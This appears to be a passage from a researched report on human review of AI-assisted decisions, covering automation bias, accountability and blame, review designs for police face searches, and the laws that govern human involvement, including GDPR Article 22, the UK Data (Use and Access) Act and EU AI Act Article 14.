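A warning can make reviewers more willing to reject advice without making them any better at judging it. Suppose a reviewer is as poor at telling right advice from wrong as the people in the datasets Berger and colleagues analysed (d′ of about 0.43). In 1,000 outputs with 20 errors, a reviewer who catches 6 errors will also overrule about 170 correct outputs. If a warning makes the reviewer suspicious enough to catch 10 errors, the number of correct outputs overruled rises to about 330. The extra caution would be worth having only if missing an error were at least about 40 times as harmful as overruling a correct output.

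The face matching experiments had mixed results on whether stating a system's accuracy helps, and none of them compared a plain "this system can make mistakes" notice with no notice.

Warnings about individual cases, like the traffic lights that doctors saw beside ChatGPT's advice, look more promising than a notice at the bottom of every page, because doctors can use them to decide which advice to check.

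*Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a 2026 Financial Times column published in The Straits Times, argues that many people trust machines even when warned not to. The students in the flight simulation fit this description well. The column also cites a Volvo test in which almost 30% of people let a partly self-driving car crash into an object on the road. That result is less relevant to advisory outputs because the car was already driving itself and people failed to step in.

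### Having to justify a decision

Accountability in these experiments means expecting to explain or defend one's actions to someone else. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested its effect on airline pilots in simulated flights. Making the pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors. Conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more, so this doesn't show that an employer could get pilots to check more by making them feel accountable.

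In a 2000 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors. Holding students accountable for other parts of the task did not reduce these errors.

What people have to answer for therefore seems to matter. An agency that sets reviewers a target of 100 cases a day holds them accountable for their speed, which gives them a reason not to check. The pilots and the students may have differed because airline pilots are already answerable for their passengers' lives. An experimenter's request to justify a simulated flight may add little to that, whereas a student taking part for course credit has had no other reason to worry about mistakes.

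In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors than those with the better one, but only when they were not held accountable. This suggests that accountability can protect against a poor aid, but the result needs repeating because there were only about 13 students in each combination of reliability and accountability.

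Accountability can also change behaviour unrelated to catching errors. In León, Chiou and Wilkins's *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, 40 people managed resources alongside an AI agent, and those who expected to justify their strategy shared more with the agent. Sharing may have been a good strategy in that task, but being anxious to appear cooperative does not necessarily make someone better at checking the system.

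### Why the instruction may not work

A person can believe the decision is theirs and still be unable or unwilling to make it independently. Several explanations are possible, and the evidence for them varies considerably.

People who follow a computer's advice may not look at the other evidence, or they may look and give it too little weight. Skitka tried to separate these explanations by showing people all the evidence. In one scenario, 70 students imagined that a computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other was failing. The students knew how reliable each source was and chose which engine to shut down. They followed the more reliable source, and when the two were equally reliable, they showed no significant preference for the computer.

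Skitka concludes that people follow wrong instructions mainly because they don't check. This is plausible for the flight simulation, where students had to track a moving target while watching everything else. But the scenarios made it unusually easy to weigh the evidence, because nobody was in a hurry, the gauges gave clear readings, and the reliability of both sources was written beside each question.

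In a scenario set in a nuclear power plant, 61 students tended to follow whichever source recommended shutting down the reactor. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), they averaged +0.36 when the computer recommended a shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges did. Some apparent deference to alarms may therefore be a preference for action, especially when doing nothing could be disastrous.

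Reviewers have to look at the faces to do a face-matching task, so failure to look can't explain their deference. Howard and colleagues' results suggest that the output changes how alike two faces seem to the reviewer. If so, telling reviewers to make their own decision won't help much, because they already believe they are doing that. An instruction to check the output should work better when people can check it against a separate fact with a clear answer, such as a gauge reading.

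Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking advice against the risk of accepting a mistake. According to *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), they found that explanations reduced over-reliance when they were easier to understand, and that people used explanations more often when good performance earned a larger reward. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) also attributes over-reliance partly to incentives that make it reasonable to accept the advice, not just to poor judgement. On this view, telling people that the decision is theirs changes neither the effort of checking nor the reward for performing well.

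People may not notice that they are making less effort. In the flight simulation, students with the aid reported as much effort and difficulty as students without it. A reviewer may therefore sincerely believe that they always check the AI's output when they don't.

People may also follow the system because doing so feels easier to defend. The Decision Lab's *Why do AI systems make responsibility feel like no one's job?*, an article from a consultancy, says that a worker's safest strategy is often to follow the tool and point to its recommendation. This would explain why accountability sometimes fails, but the article doesn't test it. The explanation also depends on which mistakes people get blamed for, since a judge may be blamed for following a recommendation to release someone. Researchers could test the idea by requiring one group to justify every override and another to justify every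 decision, then checking whether the first group accepts more wrong outputs.

Finally, people may defer because computers seem authoritative, as Skitka suggested to Aviation Today. Her own scenarios and Howard and colleagues' comparison of human and computer labels offer little support for this explanation.

### Who takes the blame

Telling a reviewer that the decision is theirs also makes them answerable for mistakes. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that this can be unfair. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation.

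Her argument starts from the fact that many people share control of an automated system, including its designers, the managers who maintain it and the regulators who approve it. But when something goes wrong, news reports and official rules tend to focus on whoever was at the controls. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators worsened an accident by shutting off pumps cooling the reactor. Headlines blamed human error, although the control room had no direct indicator of how much cooling water was in the steam generator.

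Elish's other main example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Less than five minutes before the crash, ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, so the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to take over. Two of the three had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing.

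The French investigators listed several causes, but American news outlets emphasised the pilots. Elish traces part of the problem to how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed.

Operators aren't always blamed. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and newspapers blamed the computer. The machine's operators couldn't see the fault, and months of investigation had already implicated the manufacturer by the time the accidents became widely known.

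Elish's argument has limited application to advisory outputs, because her cases involve machines that were controlling something, whereas a reviewer decides before anything is done. But being able to reject an output helps little if the reviewer can't tell when to reject it. If most careful people with the same training, time and information would have accepted a wrong match, blaming the person who did explains very little. It is more reasonable to blame an officer who had time to ask for an alibi and didn't.

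The main reply to Elish is that somebody must still be responsible. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006), Cummings warned that accountability could erode if computer systems weakened their users' sense of responsibility. The students who felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility followed more of its wrong instructions, which gives her concern some support. If an agency excused its reviewers from all blame, they might check less, and a person the agency had wronged might find nobody accountable for the decision.

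Elish calls it reasonable to hold humans responsible, because a machine can't answer to society in a way that serves justice. But she objects that "human error" usually means the operator's error and leaves out the designers'. The need for a responsible person is therefore a good reason to name the reviewer, but it doesn't justify leaving out the designers.

Offices may soon face the same problem. According to The Straits Times, Amazon has reportedly said that less senior software engineers need a more senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes. If a faulty change gets through, the company can easily identify who approved it, but whether that engineer deserves the blame depends partly on how many changes the company expected them to approve that day.

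Police officers made the final decision to arrest Alvi Choudhury, but other people had set the search threshold, kept his photograph in the database and decided what training the officers received.

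## Designing the review so that the person's judgement counts

The people who design a review choose what the reviewer sees first, how long each case can take, and what happens when the reviewer and the system disagree. Reviewers have to work within those choices even when they know the decision is theirs.

### Judging before seeing the output

Because reviewers can't defer to an output they haven't seen, a designer can ask for their own judgement and record it before showing them the output. The call worker at Allegheny's child-welfare hotline did something similar when she made a recommendation before running the risk tool. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites earlier research in which people made better decisions when they first decided alone and then saw an AI's recommendation.

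The recorded answers also let the agency calculate how often its reviewers switch to the system's answer.

This design takes time, because the reviewer works through every case unaided. People can also become attached to their first answer. If a system is far more accurate than its reviewers, an agency could therefore lose more when they ignore good advice than it gains when they catch errors.

Operators who review a candidate list can't judge the faces before the software chooses them, but the agency can hide the scores and ranking. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka say the most cautious option is to hide the scores, shuffle the candidates and leave out biographical details. Alternatively, the software could reveal the scores after the operator records a decision, and the operator would document any change.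 Stewart and Kukucka acknowledge that this wouldn't necessarily prevent bias, but a supervisor could see that an operator's opinion of a face changed when a score appeared.

Drawing on research on eyewitness line-ups, they also suggest reminding operators that the suspect may not be on the list and showing them the candidates one at a time, which discourages them from picking whoever looks most like the suspect.

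After shuffling, operators may still favour the candidate at the top of the list, as Dror's fingerprint examiners did, but that candidate will no longer usually be the closest lookalike.

Without a ranking, operators have to examine every face with equal care. At 30 seconds each, 200 candidates would take 100 minutes, so the agency needs to shorten the list before shuffling it. With good photographs, this should rarely remove the right person, who is nearly always near the top if they are in the database. With a blurred still, the right person may be much further down, and a short list could leave them out. Hiding the scores also removes useful information. Mueller's participants missed fewer impostors when they saw scores, which is a reason to reveal them later rather than withhold them entirely.

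### Linear Sequential Unmasking

Forensic scientists have developed a stricter procedure called Linear Sequential Unmasking. According to *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making*, examiners study the trace from the crime scene and record its features before they see the suspect's fingerprint or other reference material. The procedure limits how far they can change their first analysis, and they must document any changes.

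A linear approach to fingerprint comparison, in which the examiner analyses the mark from the crime scene before seeing the suspect's print, is meant to prevent circular reasoning. An examiner who has just studied the suspect's print may "find" the same details in a smudged mark. *Biased and Biasing* reports that the FBI's laboratory moved towards a more linear approach partly because an official inquiry found circular reasoning in the Mayfield case, in which examiners wrongly linked an American lawyer's fingerprint to the 2004 Madrid train bombings.

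An expanded version, which applies to other kinds of decision, withholds irrelevant information and sets the order in which experts see the rest. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains that experts should start with the least biasing, most objective and most relevant information. In a face search, an operator would study the suspect's image alone, then the candidates' faces, then the scores.

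Oberlader and Verschuere (2025), in *Bias is persistent*, tested whether the order of information matters. Their 308 participants, most with no experience of assessing risk, read about a fictitious man imprisoned for rape and answered four questions from a standard checklist used to predict reoffending. The researchers told them that the checklist, if completed correctly, put his risk below average. Participants then said whether their own assessment would match that score. Some also read details that the checklist doesn't use, such as the man's lack of empathy for his victim.

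| When participants saw the extra details | Share who departed from the score |
|---|---|
| Never | 48% |
| After completing the checklist | 72% |
| Before completing the checklist | 76% |

Nearly everyone who disagreed with the score thought the man was more dangerous than it indicated. Withholding the details made a large difference, but delaying them made almost none.

This is weaker evidence against the full procedure than it seems. Participants completed the checklist before they received the details, but they didn't record an overall judgement of the man's risk, so they had no first opinion to compare with their final one. The evidence that delay doesn't help also became much weaker when the researchers excluded 76 people who had filled in the checklist incorrectly. Kukucka, who helped to develop the expanded procedure, and Quigley-McBride questioned the study's validity. Oberlader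 and Verschuere still call the procedure promising in their reply, *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy*.

An agency should therefore withhold whatever the reviewer doesn't need and delay only the rest. An operator comparing faces doesn't need to see a criminal record, which the investigator can consider later. Psychologists who assess offenders have to read the whole file, so the agency can delay information but not withhold it.

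### Averaging separate judgements

An agency can also collect the person's and the system's answers separately and combine them by a fixed rule, so that nobody has to decide when to trust the system.

Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018), in *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, tested this on 20 difficult pairs of faces. The 184 participants included facial examiners, whose detailed comparisons can serve as evidence in court; facial reviewers, who make faster comparisons to generate leads; "super-recognisers", who are exceptionally good with faces but have no formal training; and students. Everyone except the students had three months to rate the pairs from −3 (strong support for different people) to +3 (strong support for the same person). The researchers converted each algorithm's scores to the same scale and averaged them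 with each person's ratings.

They measured accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen same-person pair receives a higher rating than a randomly chosen different-person pair. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect ordering would score 1.

| Source of the ratings | Accuracy (median for people) |
|---|---|
| 31 students | 0.68 |
| 53 fingerprint examiners | 0.76 |
| 13 super-recognisers | 0.83 |
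| 30 facial reviewers | 0.87 |
| 57 facial examiners | 0.93 |
| Best algorithm | 0.96 |
| One facial examiner averaged with the best algorithm | 1.0 |

Averaging one examiner's judgements with the best algorithm's was more accurate than averaging two examiners' judgements. The test had 12 same-person pairs and 8 different-person pairs, giving 96 possible comparisons, so the rise from 0.96 to 1.0 represents only about four comparisons.

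Averaging works best when the two judges make different mistakes. An algorithm that scored only 0.76 alone still improved an examiner's accuracy about as much as a second examiner did. But the oldest algorithm, which was no better than the typical student, added nothing. An agency therefore needs to test its own combination of staff and software before relying on an average.

A perfect score here means every same-person pair had a higher average rating than every different-person pair. The agency would still have to choose the rating above which it declares a match, and a badly chosen cut-off would produce errors.

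The benefit may also be smaller in a police search. The software has already chosen the candidates for their high scores, so averaging in the same scores would favour the lookalikes again. A different algorithm might help more, if it doesn't mistake the same people for each other.

Averaging can also override the examiner's judgement, so the system's score is no longer strictly advisory, and the agency has to decide who is responsible for the result. NIST, the US standards agency that led the research, said in 2018 that this kind of combination was not yet used in forensic casework and that the study had not tested it in an operational setting.

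### Sending disagreements to a second examiner

A simpler rule is to accept an answer when the person and the system agree and to send disagreements to a second examiner. Suppose a system makes errors on 20 of 1,000 pairs, and a reviewer who hasn't seen its answers makes errors on 15%. If their errors are independent, the reviewer will be wrong on 147 of the 980 pairs the system got right, and right on 17 of the 20 it got wrong. The second examiner therefore receives 164 disagreements, 17 of which are system errors. The other 3 system errors are accepted because the reviewer gave the same wrong answer.

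This takes far less work than having a second person check all 1,000 pairs, but the second examiner must be more accurate than the reviewer. If she also makes errors on 15% of the pairs she receives, she will add about 25 mistakes to the 3 that never reach her. That makes 28 mistakes, far fewer than the reviewer's 150 alone but more than the system's 20. To beat the system alone, her error rate on the disputed pairs must be below about 10%, and those pairs are probably harder than average.

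The assumption of independent errors is also optimistic, because two strangers who look very alike can mislead both a person and an algorithm. The reviewer could make the same 150 mistakes, but with 10 of them on pairs that the system also got wrong.

| Result for 1,000 pairs | Independent errors | Shared confusion over lookalikes |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements sent to the second examiner | 164 | 150 |
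| System errors among them | 17 | 10 |
| System errors that pass unseen | 3 | 10 |
| Second examiner's error rate must be below | 10% | 7% |

The number of unseen errors more than triples while disagreements fall, so a manager who counted only disagreements might think the review had improved.

Checking a random sample of the agreed pairs would rarely expose the problem. With shared confusion, 10 of the 850 agreed pairs are wrong, so a sample of 100 would contain about one error on average. The agency would do better to check agreed pairs that are likely to be wrong, such as those with scores near the threshold or poor images.

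A police force that considers a wrongful arrest much worse than a lost lead could also treat every disagreement as "no match". It would not need a second examiner for those cases, but it would miss more correct matches.

### Making it harder to accept without thinking

Designers can also use cognitive forcing, which adds a step that interrupts quick acceptance of an output. Buçinca and colleagues tested three versions with 199 online participants. For each picture of a meal, participants chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a suitable replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

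Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before they saw the same material.

| Help from the AI | Right ingredient, all meals | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion and explanation shown immediately | 56% | 8% |
| Suggestion and explanation with cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% |

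Cognitive forcing helped participants when the AI was wrong, but they still did much worse on those meals than people without AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so the figures imply that participants were right on about 67% of the other meals with forcing and 72% without forcing, probably because forcing also led them to reject more good advice.

The three versions didn't differ significantly, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer one. Asking for a first answer has the advantage of creating a record. A pause adds little time: 30 seconds on each of 14,000 police searches a month would total about 117 hours a month across the UK. But it helps only if operators spend the time looking at the faces.

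Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. This conclusion rests largely on correlations between participants' ratings and their results, but people who trusted the AI would probably have followed more of its errors under any design. On average, participants found the forcing designs more complex but didn't like them significantly less.

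The researchers also found that forcing mainly helped people who enjoy demanding thinking to choose both the ingredient and its replacement correctly. Few people did so when the AI was wrong. For the ingredient alone, accuracy rose by 21 percentage points among those who enjoy such thinking and by 17 points among the rest.

A step that appears on every case can also become routine, as the word "Verify" may have in Skitka's flight simulation. An agency could therefore reserve extra steps for outputs with warning signs, but reviewers might then check the remaining outputs even less.

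### Explanations people can check

Designers often add explanations so that reviewers can see where a system went wrong. In the meal experiment, the explanation included a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised. Whenever the AI was wrong, it had missed the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. Participants could have found the error by comparing the list with the picture, but few did.

Buçinca and colleagues argue that people treat the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent, without examining the explanation itself. They cite research in which explanations increased trust and over-reliance. Their own experiment can't show whether explanations helped or harmed, because no group saw the AI's suggestions without explanations.

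An explanation is most useful if checking it is quicker than doing the whole task again. Pointing to a scar in both photographs, for example, gives an operator something definite to look for, unlike a statement that the two faces' features are 92% similar.

### Reasons for accepting as well as rejecting

Some designs make it harder to reject an output than to accept it. The UK Home Office uses a tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), to recommend immigration decisions and enforcement action against particular migrants. A campaign group obtained documents about the tool, including training materials, through freedom of information requests. According to Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance.

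Privacy International complained to the data protection regulator in August 2025. Its *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025) allege that "design nudges" encourage officials to accept recommendations with little scrutiny.

The Home Office told the ICO that IPIC provides recommendations only, that staff can accept or reject each one, and that they have no targets for either. This is compatible with the campaign group's account, since rejecting a recommendation can take more work even if nobody sets a target. In a statement quoted by Privacy International, lawyers say that officials sometimes accept recommendations without giving reasons.

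The claim about one-sided reasons therefore seems credible, although it comes from a party to the dispute and the Home Office may have changed the tool since it released the documents. The claim doesn't show that officials accept more wrong recommendations as a result. To find out, the Home Office could require reasons for both accepting and rejecting recommendations in some randomly selected cases, then compare the decisions with those in other cases.

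Requiring reasons for both choices needn't take long. A related Home Office tool recommends whether people on immigration bail should keep wearing a GPS ankle tag. Privacy International reports that the Home Office carried out 1,768 tag reviews between 22 May and 14 August 2023. Spending two minutes on a written reason for each would take officials about 59 hours in total over those 12 weeks.

Officials may respond by pasting the same sentence into every case. An agency can make this harder by asking for a relevant fact from the person's file that the tool did not display. A supervisor can then check that fact.

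### Choosing reviewers by testing them

A job title is a poor guide to how well someone matches faces. In the experiment by Phillips and colleagues, 53% of facial examiners did better than 95% of students, but at least one examiner did worse than the typical student. David White, a co-author, told the news service at his university, UNSW, that this is a problem because courts commonly hear from only one examiner.

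Agencies can test staff before assigning them to this work, but one short test isn't enough. Of 100 people who each get 85% of pairs right in the long run, about 18 would score at least 19 out of 20 on a single test by luck. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* also warns against identifying super-recognisers from one test or from people's own belief that they are good with faces.

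The test should measure whether people lean towards "same person" or "different people", as well as how accurate they are. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* found that super-recognisers and forensic examiners were similarly accurate, but super-recognisers decided quickly and confidently and leaned towards "same person", while examiners were slower and didn't lean either way. *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers* (Hahn, Tang and colleagues, 2022) found that examiners also agreed with each other more. Leaning towards "same person" is risky on a candidate list, where nearly every face belongs to someone else, so examiners may be better suited to the final check.

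Stewart and Kukucka say that training people to match faces has small and inconsistent benefits, and that experience improves accuracy only if people learn whether their decisions were correct. Expertise may not protect against bias. In one experiment they cite, biasing information affected experienced crime scene investigators as much as students.

### Feedback, time and a blind second opinion

To give operators feedback, an agency needs some cases with known answers. Stewart and Kukucka suggest adding faces of people who could not have committed the crime, such as lookalikes who died before it. If an operator chooses one of these "fillers", the agency knows immediately that the choice was wrong.

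Fillers can also help estimate how many mistakes go undetected. Suppose each list has six candidates from the search and two fillers who look just as much like the suspect. If operators choose fillers 10 times in 1,000 lists, they have probably also chosen about 30 wrong candidates from the search. If the fillers look less like the suspect than the other candidates do, the true number is higher.

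Reviewers also need enough time. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which 12 people with relevant expertise checked an AI's marking of student answers. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Participants often checked every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's particular weaknesses or concentrating on borderline marks. The workshops explored what people wanted from the task, so they don't show that selective checking catches more errors.

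Before introducing a system, managers can work out how much time an operator will have for each search. An operator who reviews searches for six hours a day can spend 15 minutes on each of 24 searches, but only 6 minutes on each if a lower threshold raises the number to 60.

If a second examiner receives only pairs that the first operator called a match, she can infer the operator's decision without being told. The agency therefore needs to mix in pairs that the operator rejected. The EU rule requiring two people to confirm some biometric identifications would also achieve more if neither knew the other's answer.

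### A sample workflow for a police face search

The following workflow combines these measures. Researchers have tested some of its parts, but the studies above did not test the whole sequence. Most of the signs of failure could have an innocent explanation, so they are reasons to investigate rather than proof that the review has failed.

| Step | What happens | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prepare the search | A colleague removes case details and rejects unusable images | The colleague never rejects an image, or operators know the suspect's record |
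| 2. Study the image | The operator describes the visible features before seeing any candidate | The descriptions are nearly identical, or their timestamps are later than the list's |
| 3. Show the candidates | The software displays a short, shuffled list with fillers and without scores or records | Operators choose the first face displayed more often than the others |
| 4. Record a decision | The operator rates each face, then names one or chooses "none" | Operators often choose fillers, or spend less time per face when the queue grows |
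| 5. Reveal the scores | The operator can change the decision but must explain why | Nearly all changes favour the highest score, and later evidence often contradicts them |
| 6. Get a second opinion | An examiner judges accepted and rejected pairs without knowing which are which | The examiner accepts test pairs that are known to be wrong |
| 7. Investigate | An investigator looks for evidence outside the photographs before any arrest | Files contain no inquiries, or inquiries that began only after the arrest |
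| 8. Report the outcome | The investigator tells the operator and examiner what the inquiries found | Many searches have no recorded outcome |

The investigator should have the authority to stop at step 7 even if two people and the software agree on the face.

If an operator spends 5 minutes on the image, 12 on eight candidates and 3 on recording the decision, each search takes 20 minutes. For 14,000 searches a month, UK forces would need about 39 full-time operators, each reviewing for 120 hours a month. With the higher threshold that police chiefs briefly adopted, they would need about 10. Second opinions and investigations would take more time, and small forces might have to share examiners.

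Police looking for a kidnapped child may not have time for every step. They could skip the second opinion if a senior officer records why, and an examiner could review the match afterwards. A force should count how often it uses this exception, because officers under pressure may start to describe ordinary searches as urgent.

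## What the law requires of human review and how to test it

The law requires few of the steps in that workflow. Data protection law mostly depends on whether a person or a machine made the decision.

### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. It allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the person has given explicit consent. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision.

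The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) has made it harder for lenders to avoid this rule by having an employee make the final decision. The case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), involved SCHUFA, a German company that sells scores predicting whether people will pay their debts. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA what data it held on her, it gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

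The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. On those facts, the CJEU ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision, because the lender "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 therefore prohibits such scoring unless an exception applies.

Otherwise, the CJEU reasoned, nobody would have to explain the score. SCHUFA could refuse because it had made no decision, and the lender generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

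The CJEU inferred strong reliance from how often low scores led to refusals. It did not ask whether bank employees had formed their own view of each applicant, which makes its test much easier to apply than a test for automation bias. But the judgment sets no percentage. If a similar rule applied in the United States, Kentucky's judges, who rejected most recommendations to release, probably wouldn't meet the test for strong reliance. Allegheny's hotline staff, who screened in about two-thirds of calls labelled "mandatory", would be harder to classify.

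It is also unclear how far the ruling applies when one organisation both calculates a score and uses it. A council that runs its own risk tool can explain the result, so the gap in legal protection that worried the CJEU is smaller. Any dispute is then more likely to be about whether the council's employee really took part in the decision. Police investigations fall under a separate EU directive, not the GDPR.

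### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision came from profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as their health or reliability. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but ministers can define it in regulations if Parliament approves them.

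*Humans in the lead* (2026), a guide from the London Office of Technology and Innovation and the law firm Shoosmiths, says that review must be more than a token gesture and should be timely and competent. A reviewer who approves every output unread would presumably fail this test. It is less clear whether a reviewer like Ben, who checked 1,000 outputs and caught none of the 20 errors, would also fail. He was involved in the ordinary sense of the word, and his employer could show a court how long he spent on each case.

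If a significant decision is solely automated, the organisation must tell the person affected about it, let them respond to it and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. These safeguards don't apply if a human was meaningfully involved, although LOTI notes that other laws often require review and transparency anyway. An organisation that appoints a reviewer may therefore owe people less under this part of the law, even if the reviewer catches no errors.

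A similar test applies to police decisions that harm someone. The police can withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but they must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. These rules took effect four weeks after Alvi Choudhury's arrest. They probably wouldn't have prevented it, because the police say officers made their own visual assessment.

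A weaker test applies to the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them, so decisions that an official had the opportunity to reject but approved unread do not count.

### The EU AI Act's rules on oversight

The EU's AI Act covers human review of high-risk systems, including those used for face searches. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them "effectively". Reviewers must be able to understand a system's limitations, interpret its output correctly and reject that output.

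Article 14 also names automation bias and requires suppliers to enable reviewers to "remain aware" of this tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Awareness alone may not achieve much, since the students in Skitka's flight simulation remembered that the aid could be wrong and still followed most of its wrong instructions. Article 14 doesn't specify how to measure whether oversight works, but the word "effectively" might give a regulator grounds to ask for evidence.

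The agencies that use these systems have duties too. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires them to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support those reviewers. The agencies must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, such as face-search tools. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. "Separately" suggests that each person should do their own check, but the text doesn't require the second person to be unaware of the first one's answer. The rule doesn't cover passport gates that only confirm whether travellers are who they claim to be.

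National or EU law can also exempt police, border, migration and asylum authorities from the two-person requirement on the grounds that it is disproportionate. These authorities are among the most likely users of face searches, so the rule's effect will depend largely on how many countries use the exception.

Article 26 adds that police may not take a decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on a search of recorded images. The word "solely" is again the difficulty, because an officer who looks at the same photographs and agrees with the software has added a human judgement. Police must also get authorisation within 48 hours to search for a particular suspect. They don't need it to initially identify a potential suspect from facts directly linked to the crime, which would probably include a search using footage of an unknown burglar.

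None of these duties applies yet. The 2026 Omnibus, an amending law published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, postponed them.

| Type of system | When the oversight rules apply |
|---|---|
| New system for a listed high-risk use, such as face searches | From 2 December 2027 |
| New high-risk system in a regulated product, such as many medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| Existing system, after a significant change to its design | From the relevant date above |
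| Existing system for public authorities, without such a change | By 2 August 2030 |
| Other existing system, without such a change | Not at all |

A private clinic could therefore keep using an unchanged diagnostic system indefinitely without these rules applying. A police force that introduces a face search system before December 2027 could have until August 2030 to comply.

### Limits on what a match can justify

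Some police rules restrict what officers can do with a match, which limits the harm from a wrong match even if every reviewer accepts it.

In 2020, Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams after a facial recognition search linked him to a shoplifting. The city agreed to pay him $300,000 and change its rules, according to Ed White's Associated Press report, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* (2024). The city admits no liability in the settlement, which accompanies the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024).

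Detroit officers can no longer arrest someone, or ask for an arrest warrant, because of a match, even if a witness also picks that person from a line-up, unless they have independent and reliable evidence, such as DNA or phone data. The ACLU, which represented Williams, says in *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation’s Strongest Police Department Policy* that officers also need independent evidence before they hold a line-up.

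The line-up rule matters because a witness who saw the culprit may pick a lookalike for the same reason the software did, so the two identifications aren't independent. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, an opinion article, suggests a test that any force could use. The force would remove the software's suggested name from the file and see what reliable evidence still connects that person to the crime. By this test, the officers' visual assessment of Choudhury wouldn't count.

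Detroit's rules also let officers run a search only for certain violent crimes and the most serious home invasions, so they can no longer run one for a shoplifting. Two examiners and a supervisor must approve any match. Their report must warn the investigator that the result will always be wrong if the culprit has no photograph in the database. It must also give the age of the matched photograph and how many other photographs of that person the database holds. An investigator who learns that the database holds five pictures of a man, and that the software returned only the oldest, has reason to doubt the match.

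The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan can enforce the settlement until June 2028, and the city has promised not to weaken the rules before then. The settlement also required an audit of earlier arrests, using search records from 2017 onward. If the police found an arrest made without independent evidence, they had to tell the prosecutor.

The rule's weak point is the judgement of what counts as independent and reliable evidence, because an officer who already believes the match may accept flimsy support. If 100 people in a database closely resemble a burglar and ten of them live near the crime, knowing that a suspect lives nearby still leaves ten candidates. The rule also has a drawback, because police will sometimes have a correct match and no other evidence.

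Western Australia Police have a similar rule for live face recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a list of wanted faces. According to Eurasia Review, officers cannot arrest anyone or use other police powers on the basis of an alert alone. During a trial in 2026, the cameras scanned more than 905,000 faces and produced 209 alerts, of which 8 were wrong.

The force reported this as an error rate of 0.0009% of faces scanned. But an officer responding to an alert needs to know how often alerts were wrong, which was about 1 in 26 (3.8%). Live alerts should also be easier to check than matches from old footage, because the officer can speak to the person and establish who they are. If there is a valid warrant for that person, the officer doesn't also have to connect them to a crime. In Choudhury's case, the police knew who he was but not whether he had committed the burglary.

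### Green's case against oversight policies

Ben Green, who co-wrote the pretrial studies with Chen, criticized human oversight policies more broadly in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that these policies make flawed systems seem acceptable without providing a working check on them.

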